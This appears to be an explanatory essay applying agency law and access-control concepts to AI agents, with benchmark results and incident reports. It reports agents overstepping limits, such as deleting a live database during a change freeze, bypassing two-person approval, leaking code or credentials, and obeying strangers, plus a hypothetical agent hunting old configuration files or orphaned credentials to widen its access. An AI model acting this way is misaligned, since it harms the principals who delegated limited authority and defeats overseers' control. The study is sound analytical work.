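# Delegated Authority and Scoped Credentials as Limits on AI Agents

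## Principals, agents and credentials

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task for someone. It can search the web, send mail, edit files or place an order, and it usually chooses the steps itself. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes such systems as deciding and acting "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". Anyone who gives an AI agent a task gives it authority through instructions about what to do in their name. The agent usually also needs a credential, which is data that a service accepts as proof that its holder may do something. Passwords and keys are credentials, and so are tokens, which work only for a limited use and often for a limited time.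 A credential's scope is the set of actions, resources and conditions it allows.

A firm might use an AI agent to buy office supplies and tell it that it may spend up to 500 euros in total, with three named suppliers, until Friday at 17:00. This instruction limits the amount, the kind of goods, the sellers and the time. The agent also needs a means of paying. Can the credentials that the firm gives the agent hold it to those limits? If the agent breaks them, for example by ordering a 900-euro chair on Saturday, should the firm, the supplier or the company that built the agent pay?

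### The parties in agency law

Agency law deals with people who act through other people. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US common law on the subject, agency arises when one person (the principal) indicates that another (the agent) is to act for them and under their control, and the other agrees. The Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Agent and Principal*, a jury instruction used in that US federal appeals circuit, adds that an agent need not be paid. Kleinberger (2011), in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, gives everyday examples, such as a manager who accepts a tenant for a building's owner, or a teller who takes deposits for a bank. Agents differ from others who do something useful for a person because they agree to work under that person's control. A dry cleaner who cleans a student's suit benefits her but has not agreed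 to this, and so is not her agent.

The third party is anyone other than the principal whom the agent deals with or affects, such as the tenant, the bank's customer or the supplier of paper. A summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) divides the consequences of agency into inward ones (the duties that principal and agent owe each other) and outward ones (those that come from the agent's dealings with third parties). The agent's inward duties include being loyal and staying within its actual authority, which is the power to act that it reasonably understands the principal has given it. The main outward question is whether the principal has to honour what the agent arranged.

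An agent can breach a duty to the principal and still bind the principal to a third party. In Kleinberger's example, Rachael owns a service station and promotes Sam to general manager, but tells him to leave ordering batteries to her. Sam orders batteries anyway. Service station managers ordinarily place such orders, so Rachael is bound by the deal, and Sam is liable to her for making it. Sam had no right to bind her, but he had the power to do so through apparent authority. Apparent authority arises when something the principal said or did leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has authority.

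This doctrine was developed for people and their organisations, and Kleinberger states flatly that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in law. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, add that the law can discipline human agents by making them pay for misconduct, and sometimes by prosecuting them, but cannot do this to software. Rachael can sue Sam, but a firm whose purchasing program overspends cannot sue the program. It may have a claim against the company that provided the program, depending on the contract and the facts. The legal vocabulary is still useful, because the firm is in the position of the principal and the supplier the program buys from is in the position of the third party. An act outside the authority the firm gave is overreach, whether or not it does harm.

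### The parties in access control

Computer security has its own three roles: a user who grants access, a program that acts, and a service that checks. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) sets out a standard way of arranging them. Its example is a person who wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. Without such a standard, she would have to give the printing service her password. The printing service could then open everything in her account until she changed the password, which would also shut out every other program that relied on it. Under OAuth, she approves the request by logging in to a server that the photo site trusts. That server issues the printing service an access token, a string that stands for a specific scope and lifetime of access. The printing service presents the token to the photo site, which checks it, so she doesn't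 have to share her password.

Authentication confirms who is making a request. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) defines authorisation as determining which actions and resources are open to that party once its identity is known. A permission is a single unit of authorisation, such as being allowed to read a file but not change it. A service can authenticate a party correctly and still lack the information it needs for authorisation. For example, a web shop may know for certain that an order comes from the firm's purchasing agent but have no record of the 500-euro limit. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on identity for AI agents, points out that a static API key (a fixed string that a program sends with its requests) does not prove who is making a request, since any person or program that obtains the key can use it.

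"Principal" and "third party" have different meanings in law and computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a computer system grants authorisations, so the purchasing agent itself could be one. In Hardt's text, the "third-party application" is the printing service, the program that acts, whereas a lawyer would use "third party" for the outsider with whom an agent deals. The legal senses are better suited to asking who answers to whom, so here the principal is the firm and the third party is the supplier.

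Sometimes the third party checks the agent's authority itself, and sometimes another service does. A supplier's web shop might check the agent's token and also sell the agent the paper. If the firm's bank checks each payment instead, the supplier may never learn that there is a limit. This matters in deciding who pays, because a supplier who could see the limit is in a weaker position to complain than one who could not. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a "Triangle of Trust" model, in which user and agent, agent and service, and user and service must each establish trust separately. Often they do not, and the agent presents its user's own token. The request then looks to the service like the user's own, with no sign that a program chose to make it.

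### What an agent may do and what it can do

An agent's credentials, and the services that check them, determine what it can do, which may differ from what its instructions and the law allow. To make the two match, someone has to translate the instructions into settings that a machine enforces, and some of their meaning is usually lost.

South and colleagues show the difference with an agent that books a holiday. The user could paste credit card details into the agent's prompt, the text that instructs the model, and ask it to keep to a budget. The budget then holds only as long as the model behaves reliably and nobody tricks it. Alternatively, the user could authorise the agent to buy on particular booking services, where the card details are stored securely and the service can enforce the same budget even if the agent tries to exceed it.

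The same gap arises without AI. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a licence plate in return for money, in what turned out to be an FBI operation. He logged in from his patrol car with valid credentials, which let him run the search even though his department allowed such searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal statute against hacking, but the Supreme Court sided with him. Writing for the Court in *Van Buren v. United States*, Barrett (2021) explained that the relevant clause covers people who obtain information from areas of a computer to which their access does not extend, but not people who have improper motives for obtaining information that is otherwise available to them. The department's rule about purpose had not prevented the search, and breaking it was not a crime under that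 clause.

A limit in an AI agent's instructions is often missing from its credential. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a user who allows an agent to send a certain summary to one person, Alice. The system correctly records the content and the recipient but issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly finds the credential valid, so it would also accept a message to Bob. Many agents have even broader credentials. According to NIST, it has quickly become common for people to give agents their own personal and work credentials, and an agent with its user's login can do more or less whatever the user can. If the purchasing agent pays with a company card that has a limit of 5,000 euros, it can spend the full amount even if the firm told it to spend less.

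An agent can also have authority that it cannot use. The firm's token might expire an hour early because somebody confused two time zones, or a named supplier might switch to a payment company that the firm's bank blocks. As Zhou and Zhang observe, controls that are too tight prevent useful work but keep the restrictions intact. They create danger indirectly, because a firm that keeps losing legitimate orders will be tempted to hand over a broader credential.

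Zhou and Zhang state the requirement formally, and a simplified version is enough here. Let *M* be the set of actions that the principal allows and *C* the set of actions that the credentials and checks let through. The controls hold the agent to its authority when

*C* ⊆ *M*,

that is, when everything the agent can do is something it may do. Actions in *C* but outside *M* are the room for overreach. Actions in *M* but outside *C* are permitted work that the controls block. The full version includes a mapping from the operations that a service carries out to the terms of the policy, because a service deals in requests and arguments while the principal thinks in recipients and purchases. If that mapping is wrong, the check can pass and the limit still fail.

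The purchasing agent's 500-euro limit is a weekly total, so whether an order falls inside *M* depends on the orders before it. If the agent places three 200-euro orders in a week, the first two are within its authority and the third is not. The sets therefore have to contain whole histories of action, which is how Zhou and Zhang treat cumulative limits. A payment service that checks each order against 500 euros without counting earlier ones would limit the size of each order instead of the weekly total.

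Even a credential that satisfies *C* ⊆ *M* may allow more than it should. Under the rule of least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (Saltzer and Schroeder, reproduced in Levchenko's 2017 computer security lecture, *Principles*). Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. If the firm needs only 120 euros' worth of paper, a credential good for 500 euros is within the agent's authority but exceeds what the job requires. The rule is easy to state for a program that does the same thing every day. Booth and colleagues pose as an open question how to apply it to an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable when it starts work.

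### What "misaligned" covers

A misaligned agent is an AI agent that pursues something other than what its principal wants, through misunderstanding or through aims of its own. In mild cases, the agent misreads an instruction or fills a gap in it badly. The purchasing agent might decide, for example, that a coffee machine is an office supply. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. Its user would presumably have said no, but no principal can list every constraint in advance, and Riedl and Desai regard this as a problem that agency law and computer science share.

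Some failures involve an interest that conflicts with the principal's. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, but buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, but a credential that perfectly enforced the price limit would allow the purchase. The conflicting interest is the company's, and the agent need not have any aim of its own.

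In the most extreme case, an agent has a settled aim that it keeps from one task to the next. Suppose the purchasing agent wanted computing power outside the firm's control. It might buy gift cards that a supplier's system files under stationery, or search old configuration files for a second credential. Such a search does not prove that an agent has a settled aim. In its post, NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit vulnerabilities or use orphaned credentials, which have no current owner, to widen its access. NIST attributes this to the way agents try many paths towards the goals people give them.

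These cases put different demands on a credential. An agent that misread "office supplies" will probably do better with a clearer instruction, and its errors are not aimed at the places where *C* is wider than *M*, so a crude spending cap may be enough to limit the losses. An agent with its own aims may follow instructions only while they suit it, so clarifying them achieves little and the credential has to restrict what it can do. Such an agent will also choose whichever available action serves its aim best. If nothing checks the running total, it could use that gap to cost the firm a great deal in an afternoon, whereas the gap could go unnoticed for months with an agent that merely makes mistakes.

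The difference also affects who should pay. A firm that wrote a vague instruction contributed to the misreading and could have prevented it by writing a better one. That is harder to say of a firm whose agent worked around a clear instruction, and in that case the company that built the agent seems the more natural one to pay.

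## What actual authority permits and how often AI agents exceed it

The purchasing agent's instruction specifies office supplies, a budget of 500 euros, three suppliers and a deadline. It does not mention delivery charges, tax, or what to do if the usual paper is out of stock, and anyone deciding whether the agent exceeded its authority will need answers on such points. Instructions to human employees often leave the same gaps, and the law of actual authority consists largely of rules for filling them.

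### Express and implied authority

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent has actual authority for an act if, when acting, it reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to act that way. The belief must accord with the principal's "manifestations" to the agent, meaning what the principal has said or done. Wishes that the firm never communicated therefore do not limit the agent, and the agent gains no authority by misreading the firm's instructions to suit itself. A supplier cannot enlarge the agent's authority by assuring it that the firm won't mind. Because the test applies at the time of the act, authority can shrink without a new instruction. For example, an agent that learns the office is about to close probably can't reasonably believe that the firm still wants forty boxes of paper.

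Express authority is the part of actual authority that the principal puts into words, and implied authority covers what the words leave out. Open Casebook, a collection of free legal teaching texts, quotes section 2.02(1), which extends actual authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives. Its example is a request to repair some brakes. The repairer hardly needs express permission to turn a half-inch socket anticlockwise, but the request would not authorize opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Ordering brake parts falls between these extremes, and most people would probably allow it if the repair required them.

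Riedl and Desai describe a principal who asks an agent to send a document by overnight mail, to arrive by 10 a.m. and cost no more than $100, but doesn't name a carrier. UPS charges $95 and the US Postal Service $75. If the Postal Service has been unreliable lately, an agent that picks UPS has probably acted reasonably and within its authority, despite the higher price. An agent that spends $150 has broken an express limit, and a human agent might have to pay the $50 difference.

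The purchasing agent may pay for delivery on the same reasoning. The firm wants the paper in its office, so an ordinary delivery charge is incidental to buying it. If the paper costs 460 euros and delivery 15, the order comes to 475 euros and is within the limit. If the paper costs 490 euros, the same charge takes the order to 505 euros and the agent has no authority to place it. Unless the office had run out of paper, a same-day courier at 60 euros would be hard to justify even within the limit, because the task still determines what the agent may spend money on.

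Tax is a harder case. Suppose the agent orders goods for 450 euros and 20 per cent value added tax brings the bill to 540. A firm that reclaims the tax may not count it as spending. If the agent has records showing that the firm's earlier budgets all excluded tax, placing the order could be reasonable even though the manager who wrote the instruction meant the 500-euro limit to include it. The agent would then have acted within its actual authority but against the manager's wishes. An agent that is misaligned only in that it misunderstands an instruction does not always exceed its authority, because the legal test makes the principal bear part of the risk of an unclear instruction.

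Whether the agent may accept a substitute product depends on how narrowly the firm described what it wanted. The firm asked for office supplies in general, so another brand of paper of the same size, weight and price is within the instruction. If it had asked for the printer manufacturer's own toner, a careful buyer would ask before accepting a cheaper compatible cartridge, which might print just as well but affect the warranty. Buying the right cartridge from a fourth supplier would breach an express limit. This is true even if the purchase looked sensible, since the firm may have had reasons for naming only three.

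*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on the Restatement's official comments to show how much an agent must interpret its instructions. Even when those instructions are detailed and clear, the agent has to decide how to act when the time comes, inferring "in a reasonable manner" what the principal wants. Principals leave some gaps deliberately because they expect the agent to know more when the matter arises. The agent must sometimes seek clarification, which protects the principal's control but also takes the principal's time, so an agent that asks about every minor purchase saves the firm very little.

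Section 8.09 requires an agent to act only within its actual authority and to comply with the principal's lawful instructions about how it acts. An agent can violate the second requirement while meeting the first. Suppose the firm tells the purchasing agent to forward each receipt on the day of the order. If the agent buys the right paper at the right price but forgets to forward the receipt, it has disobeyed an instruction, but it had authority to make the purchase.

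### Whether an AI agent can hold authority

These rules assume that an agent can hold a reasonable belief, but whether software can do so in any legally relevant sense is disputed. Under comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement, which Kolt quotes, computer programs cannot be principals or agents at common law and are instead "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Powell, writing on autonomous systems and agency law, gives the underlying rule that only a person can be a principal or an agent. Agency also requires the agent's consent, which a program has no legal capacity to give. On this view, the firm's purchasing agent is a tool for ordering paper, like a fax machine.

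Kolt describes this as the apparent consensus but points out that the comment has little support. The words "at present" leave room for a different rule as technology changes, and the Restatement cites only one supporting article, from 2000, without mentioning earlier scholars who disagreed. One of them, Fischer, had argued that the law should treat a computer like a human agent whenever a principal uses it as one. Others side with the Restatement, including Bayern, who thinks agency law would needlessly complicate the legal response when an algorithm does something unexpected. Chopra and White suggest a continuum, with the case for applying agency law growing stronger as a system becomes more autonomous.

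Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, raises a serious objection to that compromise. A principal is generally not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority, and the hardest AI cases arise when a system acts outside its user's control or direction. Treating the system as a legal agent in those cases could free the user from liability and leave responsibility with software that cannot bear it. This is a good reason not to let authority alone decide who compensates an injured outsider. It is a weaker objection to using authority to decide whether the software did what its user asked, because a firm can call an order unauthorised and still have to pay for it.

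Kolt uses agency law in this second way, as "an analytic lens", without arguing that AI agents are agents in law. A manager reviewing last week's orders, a court, or a researcher designing a test could compare the purchasing agent's conduct with what a reasonable human buyer would have done given the same instruction and records. They wouldn't have to establish what the software believes, because the comparison is with an imagined person.

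The comparison is most useful when an agent has discretion. In Kolt's example, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and a few months to earn $1 million through online retail. The instruction leaves open which platform to use, what transactions to make, which customers to target and how to market to them. Under long-standing law, an agent with such a mandate should make reasonable inferences about what the principal wants and ask when necessary. This rule can be applied to AI agents almost unchanged. Kolt suggests training them to remain uncertain about their principals' goals, which should make them more likely to ask.

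The duty to share information is harder to apply to AI agents. An agent usually knows things about its own abilities and actions that its principal does not, so the law requires it to pass on facts the principal would want to have. Kolt notes that researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports this accurately. A firm that sees only the final order may never find out that its agent passed over a cheaper listing. The firm needs some record of the alternatives to apply the reasonable buyer standard, and the agent's own account may be a poor one.

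Kolt finds limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest, the usual source of trouble with human agents. But profit-making companies build the most advanced systems, and those systems do not by default show their users the single-minded loyalty expected under the law. Because a human agent has a duty of loyalty, the principal does not have to write out every prohibition. Kolt accepts that translating this duty for AI is, on some level, the alignment problem itself. Even if a court declared an AI agent to be a fiduciary (someone who must put another's interests first), engineers would still have to make it behave like one.

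Riedl and Desai match actual authority to what computer scientists call specification, the objective that a user or developer gives a system. They match implied authority to value alignment, which is meant to keep the system within unwritten limits. Developers have largely settled on training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but Riedl and Desai argue that these aims leave out loyalty to the user and disclosure of whom the agent acts for.

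In one variant of Riedl and Desai's $500 shopping example, the agent has no deal with a seller but still chooses the more expensive of two identical phonographs. It does so because that phonograph's seller has committed to ending animal cruelty, a value the model learned in training. The purchase harms nobody in the ordinary sense, but it is disloyal because the user has paid extra for a preference that came from the developer. Riedl and Desai warn against equating software with human agents and propose agency law as a guide for developers, and possibly for courts assessing liability, so their proposal does not depend on rejecting comment e.

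*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, makes the fullest case against the analogy. Its first objection is that agency law assumes one principal and one agent at each link, whereas several parties shape what an AI agent does: the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer of the surrounding software, and the user. The user cannot see or change most of these influences. An earlier draft of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, shows how the roles vary by product. A traveller who books a flight through Alaska Airlines' own AI agent is at best a third party, since that agent acts for the airline. If a novice author signs up with a hypothetical literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch books, the author has an agency relationship with the company, not the software.

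The firm's position is simpler. It gave its purchasing agent the task, the budget and the means of paying, so it is the natural principal even though other companies built the tool. The objection still matters for those companies. The earlier draft considers whether the software might be a subagent, meaning an agent that another agent (here, the provider) appoints. It rejects the idea because a subagent must answer personally to the principal and put the principal's interests above those of the agent that appointed it. An AI agent has no means of answering personally, and developers' instructions take precedence over the user's for reasons of safety and security.

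Cheong and colleagues also argue that AI agents cannot fulfil an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Obedience bears most directly on authority. They cite research in which models miss more of a user's constraints as the constraints multiply or the conversation grows longer. Models also follow some instructions they should refuse, and cannot reliably tell who is instructing them, because the user's request and the text of a web page reach the model through the same channel. Shapira and colleagues documented a case in which an agent wiped out one email by resetting the whole mail server. Another agent went along with a stranger's request about files, even though it had recognised that it should check with its owner first.

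These cases damage any claim that AI agents are ready to serve as legal agents, but they also show that the concept of authority still works as a measure. Resetting a mail server is neither necessary nor incidental to deleting one email, and one can say so without deciding whether the software owed anyone a duty. Cheong and colleagues' stronger argument is that, because legal penalties cannot discipline software, the legal standard becomes a design specification, which a provider or principal has to anticipate and write into the system before a failure occurs. Any pressure to do so has to fall on the people and companies around the agent.

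In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) calls developers "shadow principals" because they exert "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over an agent that supposedly acts for its user. Like Cheong and colleagues, Lee thinks that present agency law cannot properly account for them, but Lee proposes to reconfigure its tools and keep using them. Section 2.01 already offers a starting point, because only the principal's manifestations create actual authority. If a developer's hidden instruction steers the purchasing agent to a fourth supplier, the instruction adds nothing to what the firm allowed, and the order still exceeds the agent's authority. But if the product's manual explains that the agent rounds orders up to full cartons, and the firm reads this and uses the agent anyway, the firm has arguably authorised the rounding. The difficult cases are those where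 a user could have discovered the developer's influence only with a great deal of effort.

### How often agents overreach in tests

Whether an AI agent keeps to its instructions does not depend on its legal status, and researchers have begun to measure it separately from the tools that could enforce the limits. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the broadest such test, AuthorizationBench, which dates from October 2026 and is designed around the Restatement's idea of agency. The paper begins with a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent supplies the list, but has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotional messages. The user loses nothing of value, so a test that measured only harm would pass the agent, even though it exceeded its authority by acting when the user had asked only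 for suggestions.

Each task in AuthorizationBench has an "authorisation contract" with three parts: the principal's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions outside the instruction. In one task, the principal asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum, but does not authorise it to post there. A run counts as overreach if the agent takes any listed action. Judges assess completion separately, so an agent that posts the principal's confidential code on the forum and then reports the correct fix has both completed the task and overreached.

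Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, from sources such as news reports, online forums and research papers. They turned these into 44 tasks and produced 242 more by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286. The pressures resemble those of ordinary work. An old instruction may seem to still apply, the permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or someone without authority, such as a salesperson chatting with a purchasing agent, may present an extra action as reasonable and urgent.

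The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort, each in three harnesses. A harness is the software that turns a model into an agent by supplying tools and managing its steps. That gave 24 configurations and 24 × 286 = 6,864 runs. The services were mock-ups, and the researchers deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, so each was in *C*, the set of actions the controls let through, but outside *M*, the set the principal allows. A simulated principal answered questions, refused anything outside the instruction, and otherwise said nothing.

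The agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. Among the configurations tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort had the lowest rate, 10.5%, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 at high effort had the highest, 26.6%, both in OpenAI's harness. The evidence doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built the tasks from known failures and put a source of pressure into each, so the rate applies to situations where overreach is already plausible. Many everyday tasks have no such pressure. The rate also doesn't account for any protection that access controls would give.

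Other features of the test could make the figure too low. It counts only the actions on each task's list, so it misses overreach that nobody foresaw. Runs ended after about five minutes or 35 turns, which excludes failures that develop over days. When the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, the agents overreached at least once in 24.3% of the sets of three. That figure is more relevant than the single-run rate to a firm that gives its agent much the same job every week.

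AuthorizationBench's list of forbidden actions also differs somewhat from the legal test. One of the benchmark's pressures is a phrase with two plausible readings, only one of which matches what the principal meant. An agent that chooses the other reading counts as overreaching, but under section 2.01 its understanding might have been reasonable and the act therefore authorised. The benchmark could also miss an act that exceeds the agent's authority. In one task, the principal asks the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and it adds the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer thought this went beyond the instruction, whereas the AI judge treated the additions as context. The two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs they both assessed for overreach, so such disputes were rare in that sample.

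Task success was a poor guide to whether an agent had stayed within its authority. Of the 6,327 runs in which agents completed the task, 19.1% involved overreach, almost the same share as in all runs. More reasoning did not reliably reduce overreach either. The overall rate was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort, but the effect differed by model. High effort lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 17.0% to 13.9% and raised that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 from 16.2% to 19.6%.

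Zhang and colleagues found that agents overreached more often under ordinary pressure than under attack. They used 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of the pressure. In one version the agent met a malicious injection, which is text that an outsider plants to redirect it, and in the other it met an ordinary pressure. Agents overreached in 17.6% of the malicious versions and 23.5% of the benign ones, and the direction was the same for all four models. Developers have worked hard on resistance to injected commands, which may explain part of the gap. A firm that defends its purchasing agent only against fraudsters would leave it exposed to the more frequent problem in these tests. A separate set of 91 pairs compared overreach that caused direct harm with overreach that did not. The rates were 17.9% and 20.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

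Agents overreached in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the principal a question before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of task. It fits the legal idea that an agent in doubt should ask, but it does not prove that asking prevents overreach, because configurations that ask more may also be more cautious in other ways. The timing of the questions is also a problem, since in 68.4% of the 313 overreaching runs in which the agent consulted the principal, it did so only after the first forbidden act. The simulated principal was also always available and never reversed a decision, whereas a real manager might take days to answer, or approve the tenth request of the day without reading it.

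### Coding agents and unstated limits

Programming offers a closer look at the difference between express and implied limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive a harmless request and do more than it calls for. In the notation above, an action is "overeager" if it lies outside *M* and either changes something on the computer or reads material the researchers had marked as sensitive. Merely considering such an action does not count.

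In a typical scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, an old configuration file, holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four products in the paper's illustration destroyed the credentials, yet they would have scored full marks on a test of task completion because they had tidied the directory.

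The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, across four agent products and six underlying models. Qu and colleagues tested each scenario with scripted cautious, moderate and overeager behaviour, and kept it only if the overeager script set off traps that the cautious one avoided. They recorded commands and file operations, and switched off the permission checks that might have stopped the agent. Selecting scenarios this way makes them good at telling agents apart, but it also means that, as with AuthorizationBench, the resulting rates do not carry over to everyday programming.

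Their most useful experiment ran each scenario in two versions, identical except that only one stated what the user had consented to. On matched scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Code overreached in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. Removing the statement also raised the rate for every model the researchers could compare across products, by between 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points. They treat this mainly as a warning to test designers, since an agent that has read the boundary no longer has to infer it. The result is also fairly good news for principals, because these agents could follow a stated limit, though they had much more trouble with one they had to infer.

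In legal terms, the agents handled express authority better than implied authority. A longer instruction may be a good remedy for a narrow, repetitive task. The firm could tell its purchasing agent whether the 500 euros includes tax and delivery. But it cannot foresee every old configuration file, and the research that Cheong and colleagues cite suggests that agents start to miss constraints as the list grows.

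The product around the model mattered even more in this study. OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues, had overeager rates of 0.2% to 4.5%. The three more permissive products, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product that ran it. The product made little difference in AuthorizationBench, where the averages for three harnesses, including OpenHands, fell between 18.1% and 19.7%. The tasks and settings differed, so the safest reading is that stopping to ask can make a large difference when the danger is a destructive command, but that the choice of product alone guarantees little.

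A related benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), adaptively generates scenarios to elicit overeager behaviour. Across four agent products and five models, 19.51% of runs on harmless tasks were overeager. This is close to AuthorizationBench's 19.2%, but probably by coincidence, because both figures depend heavily on how hard the designers made the tasks. In one *SNARE* scenario, the user asks only to migrate an old database, and all four agents shown expose the live system's credentials in the process.

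### Overreach in actual use

Records of real incidents show what agents do outside artificial tests, though the records have gaps. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 types of failure. One type, "boundary violation", covers agents that reached or acted beyond what their users understood they had delegated. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live database during a freeze on changes, then reported that it had done so without permission. In another case that year, Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

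All 12 types occurred both when users took part in each step and when agents worked largely alone. Greater autonomy changed how far the damage spread and whether anyone could undo it. The founder learned of the deletion only afterwards, and the people who lost the cloud service had never dealt with the agent. Such databases contain failures that somebody noticed and that journalists or others thought worth reporting. They show that agents exceed their authority outside the laboratory, but nobody knows how many runs go without incident for each failure reported.

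*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) draws on users' own accounts. The researchers collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. They drew up categories by hand from 120 posts that described a failure, then used a language model to search larger samples for types they had missed. This produced 23 categories in seven groups. A "delegation failure" here is any departure from how the user expected the agent to carry out the work. That includes exceeding the authority given, but also misreporting what the agent did and using up time and money without making progress. It excludes plain inability, such as failing to solve a programming problem.

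An automatic classifier found at least one such failure in 4,367 of the posts, or about 2.7%. Like the benchmark figures, this percentage does not measure how often agents overreach. People post about what annoys or surprises them, many posts do not describe a delegated task, and coding communities dominate the sample. The researchers also tuned the classifier to avoid false alarms, and in their check it missed roughly a third of the failures that human readers had found. They used Reddit to identify kinds of failure, then asked 73 experienced users in a separate study how common and how serious each kind was.

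Those users rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. People who had never met a given failure also expected it to be harder to spot than people who had. This is an example of Kolt's problem of information, because a principal can object only to overreach it knows about. The firm will see a 900-euro chair on its next invoice, but it may never learn that its purchasing agent sent a supplier the prices a competitor had quoted. Exposure of sensitive information was the failure that the fewest participants had encountered. It may be rare, or users may seldom discover it.

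## When outsiders may rely on an agent's apparent authority

Suppose the purchasing agent orders 5,000 euros' worth of chairs from one of the three named suppliers. The order is ten times the firm's limit, so the agent had no actual authority to place it. But the supplier has never seen the agent's instructions and knows only that an order arrived in the firm's name. Its best argument for payment is likely to be apparent authority, which protects outsiders from limits they had no good way of knowing about.

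### What the supplier has to show

Under section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an "agent or other actor" has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the actor may act for the principal, and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations". The supplier therefore has to show that it believed the agent could order the chairs, that this belief was reasonable, and that it came from something the firm said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that this differs from actual authority because the reasonable belief must be the third party's, not the agent's. Apparent authority is therefore easier to apply to software, since nobody has to establish what the purchasing agent believed.

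Where the belief comes from matters because an agent cannot create apparent authority for itself. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.6 Apparent Agency*, such authority can never arise "solely from the acts of the alleged agent". Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, give the example of a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she may buy new products for the bar. Her word alone would not be enough, but the distributor can rely on the job the bar gave her, just as Sam's battery supplier could rely on Sam's job. Likewise, if the purchasing agent writes to the supplier that it may spend up to 10,000 euros, the supplier still needs something from the firm, such as an email introducing the agent or a history of paying for its orders.

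Whether an outsider's reliance is reasonable depends on the circumstances. The Supreme Court of Iowa (1928) quoted the rule that an outsider who has confirmed the general scope of an agency need not search for "secret qualifications or limitations" unless something gives them reason to inquire. A furniture dealer that regularly sells to offices might find nothing odd in an order for 5,000 euros of chairs, but a stationer that has sold the firm 60 euros of paper a week for two years should probably check the agent's authority before filling the same order. Australian law similarly treats a principal's internal limits as irrelevant unless somebody communicates them to third parties, according to the law firm Thomsons.

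The doctrine exists because checking an agent's actual authority is expensive. Singapore Law Watch explains that if only actual authority could bind a principal, doing business through agents would cost substantially more. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) adds that if the law favoured principals in every respect, they could keep their agents' profitable contracts and disown the bad ones, so nobody could safely deal with an agent. The firm chose the purchasing agent and wrote its instructions, so it is better able than the outsider to prevent a misunderstanding about the agent's authority. It can remain responsible even after it withdraws the agent's actual authority.

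### Estoppel and ratification

The supplier may be unable to point to any manifestation by the firm, perhaps because the chairs were the agent's first order and the firm had never mentioned the agent to anyone. Section 2.05 of the Restatement, on estoppel, makes the firm liable in some of these cases. The supplier must have justifiably changed its position for the worse because it believed the order was the firm's. The firm must have either caused that belief, intentionally or carelessly, or known of it and taken no reasonable steps to correct it. Suppose the supplier emails the firm's office manager to say that it will start cutting the upholstery on Monday, and the manager realises that the agent has made a mistake but does not reply. If the supplier then cuts the fabric, it has a good claim.

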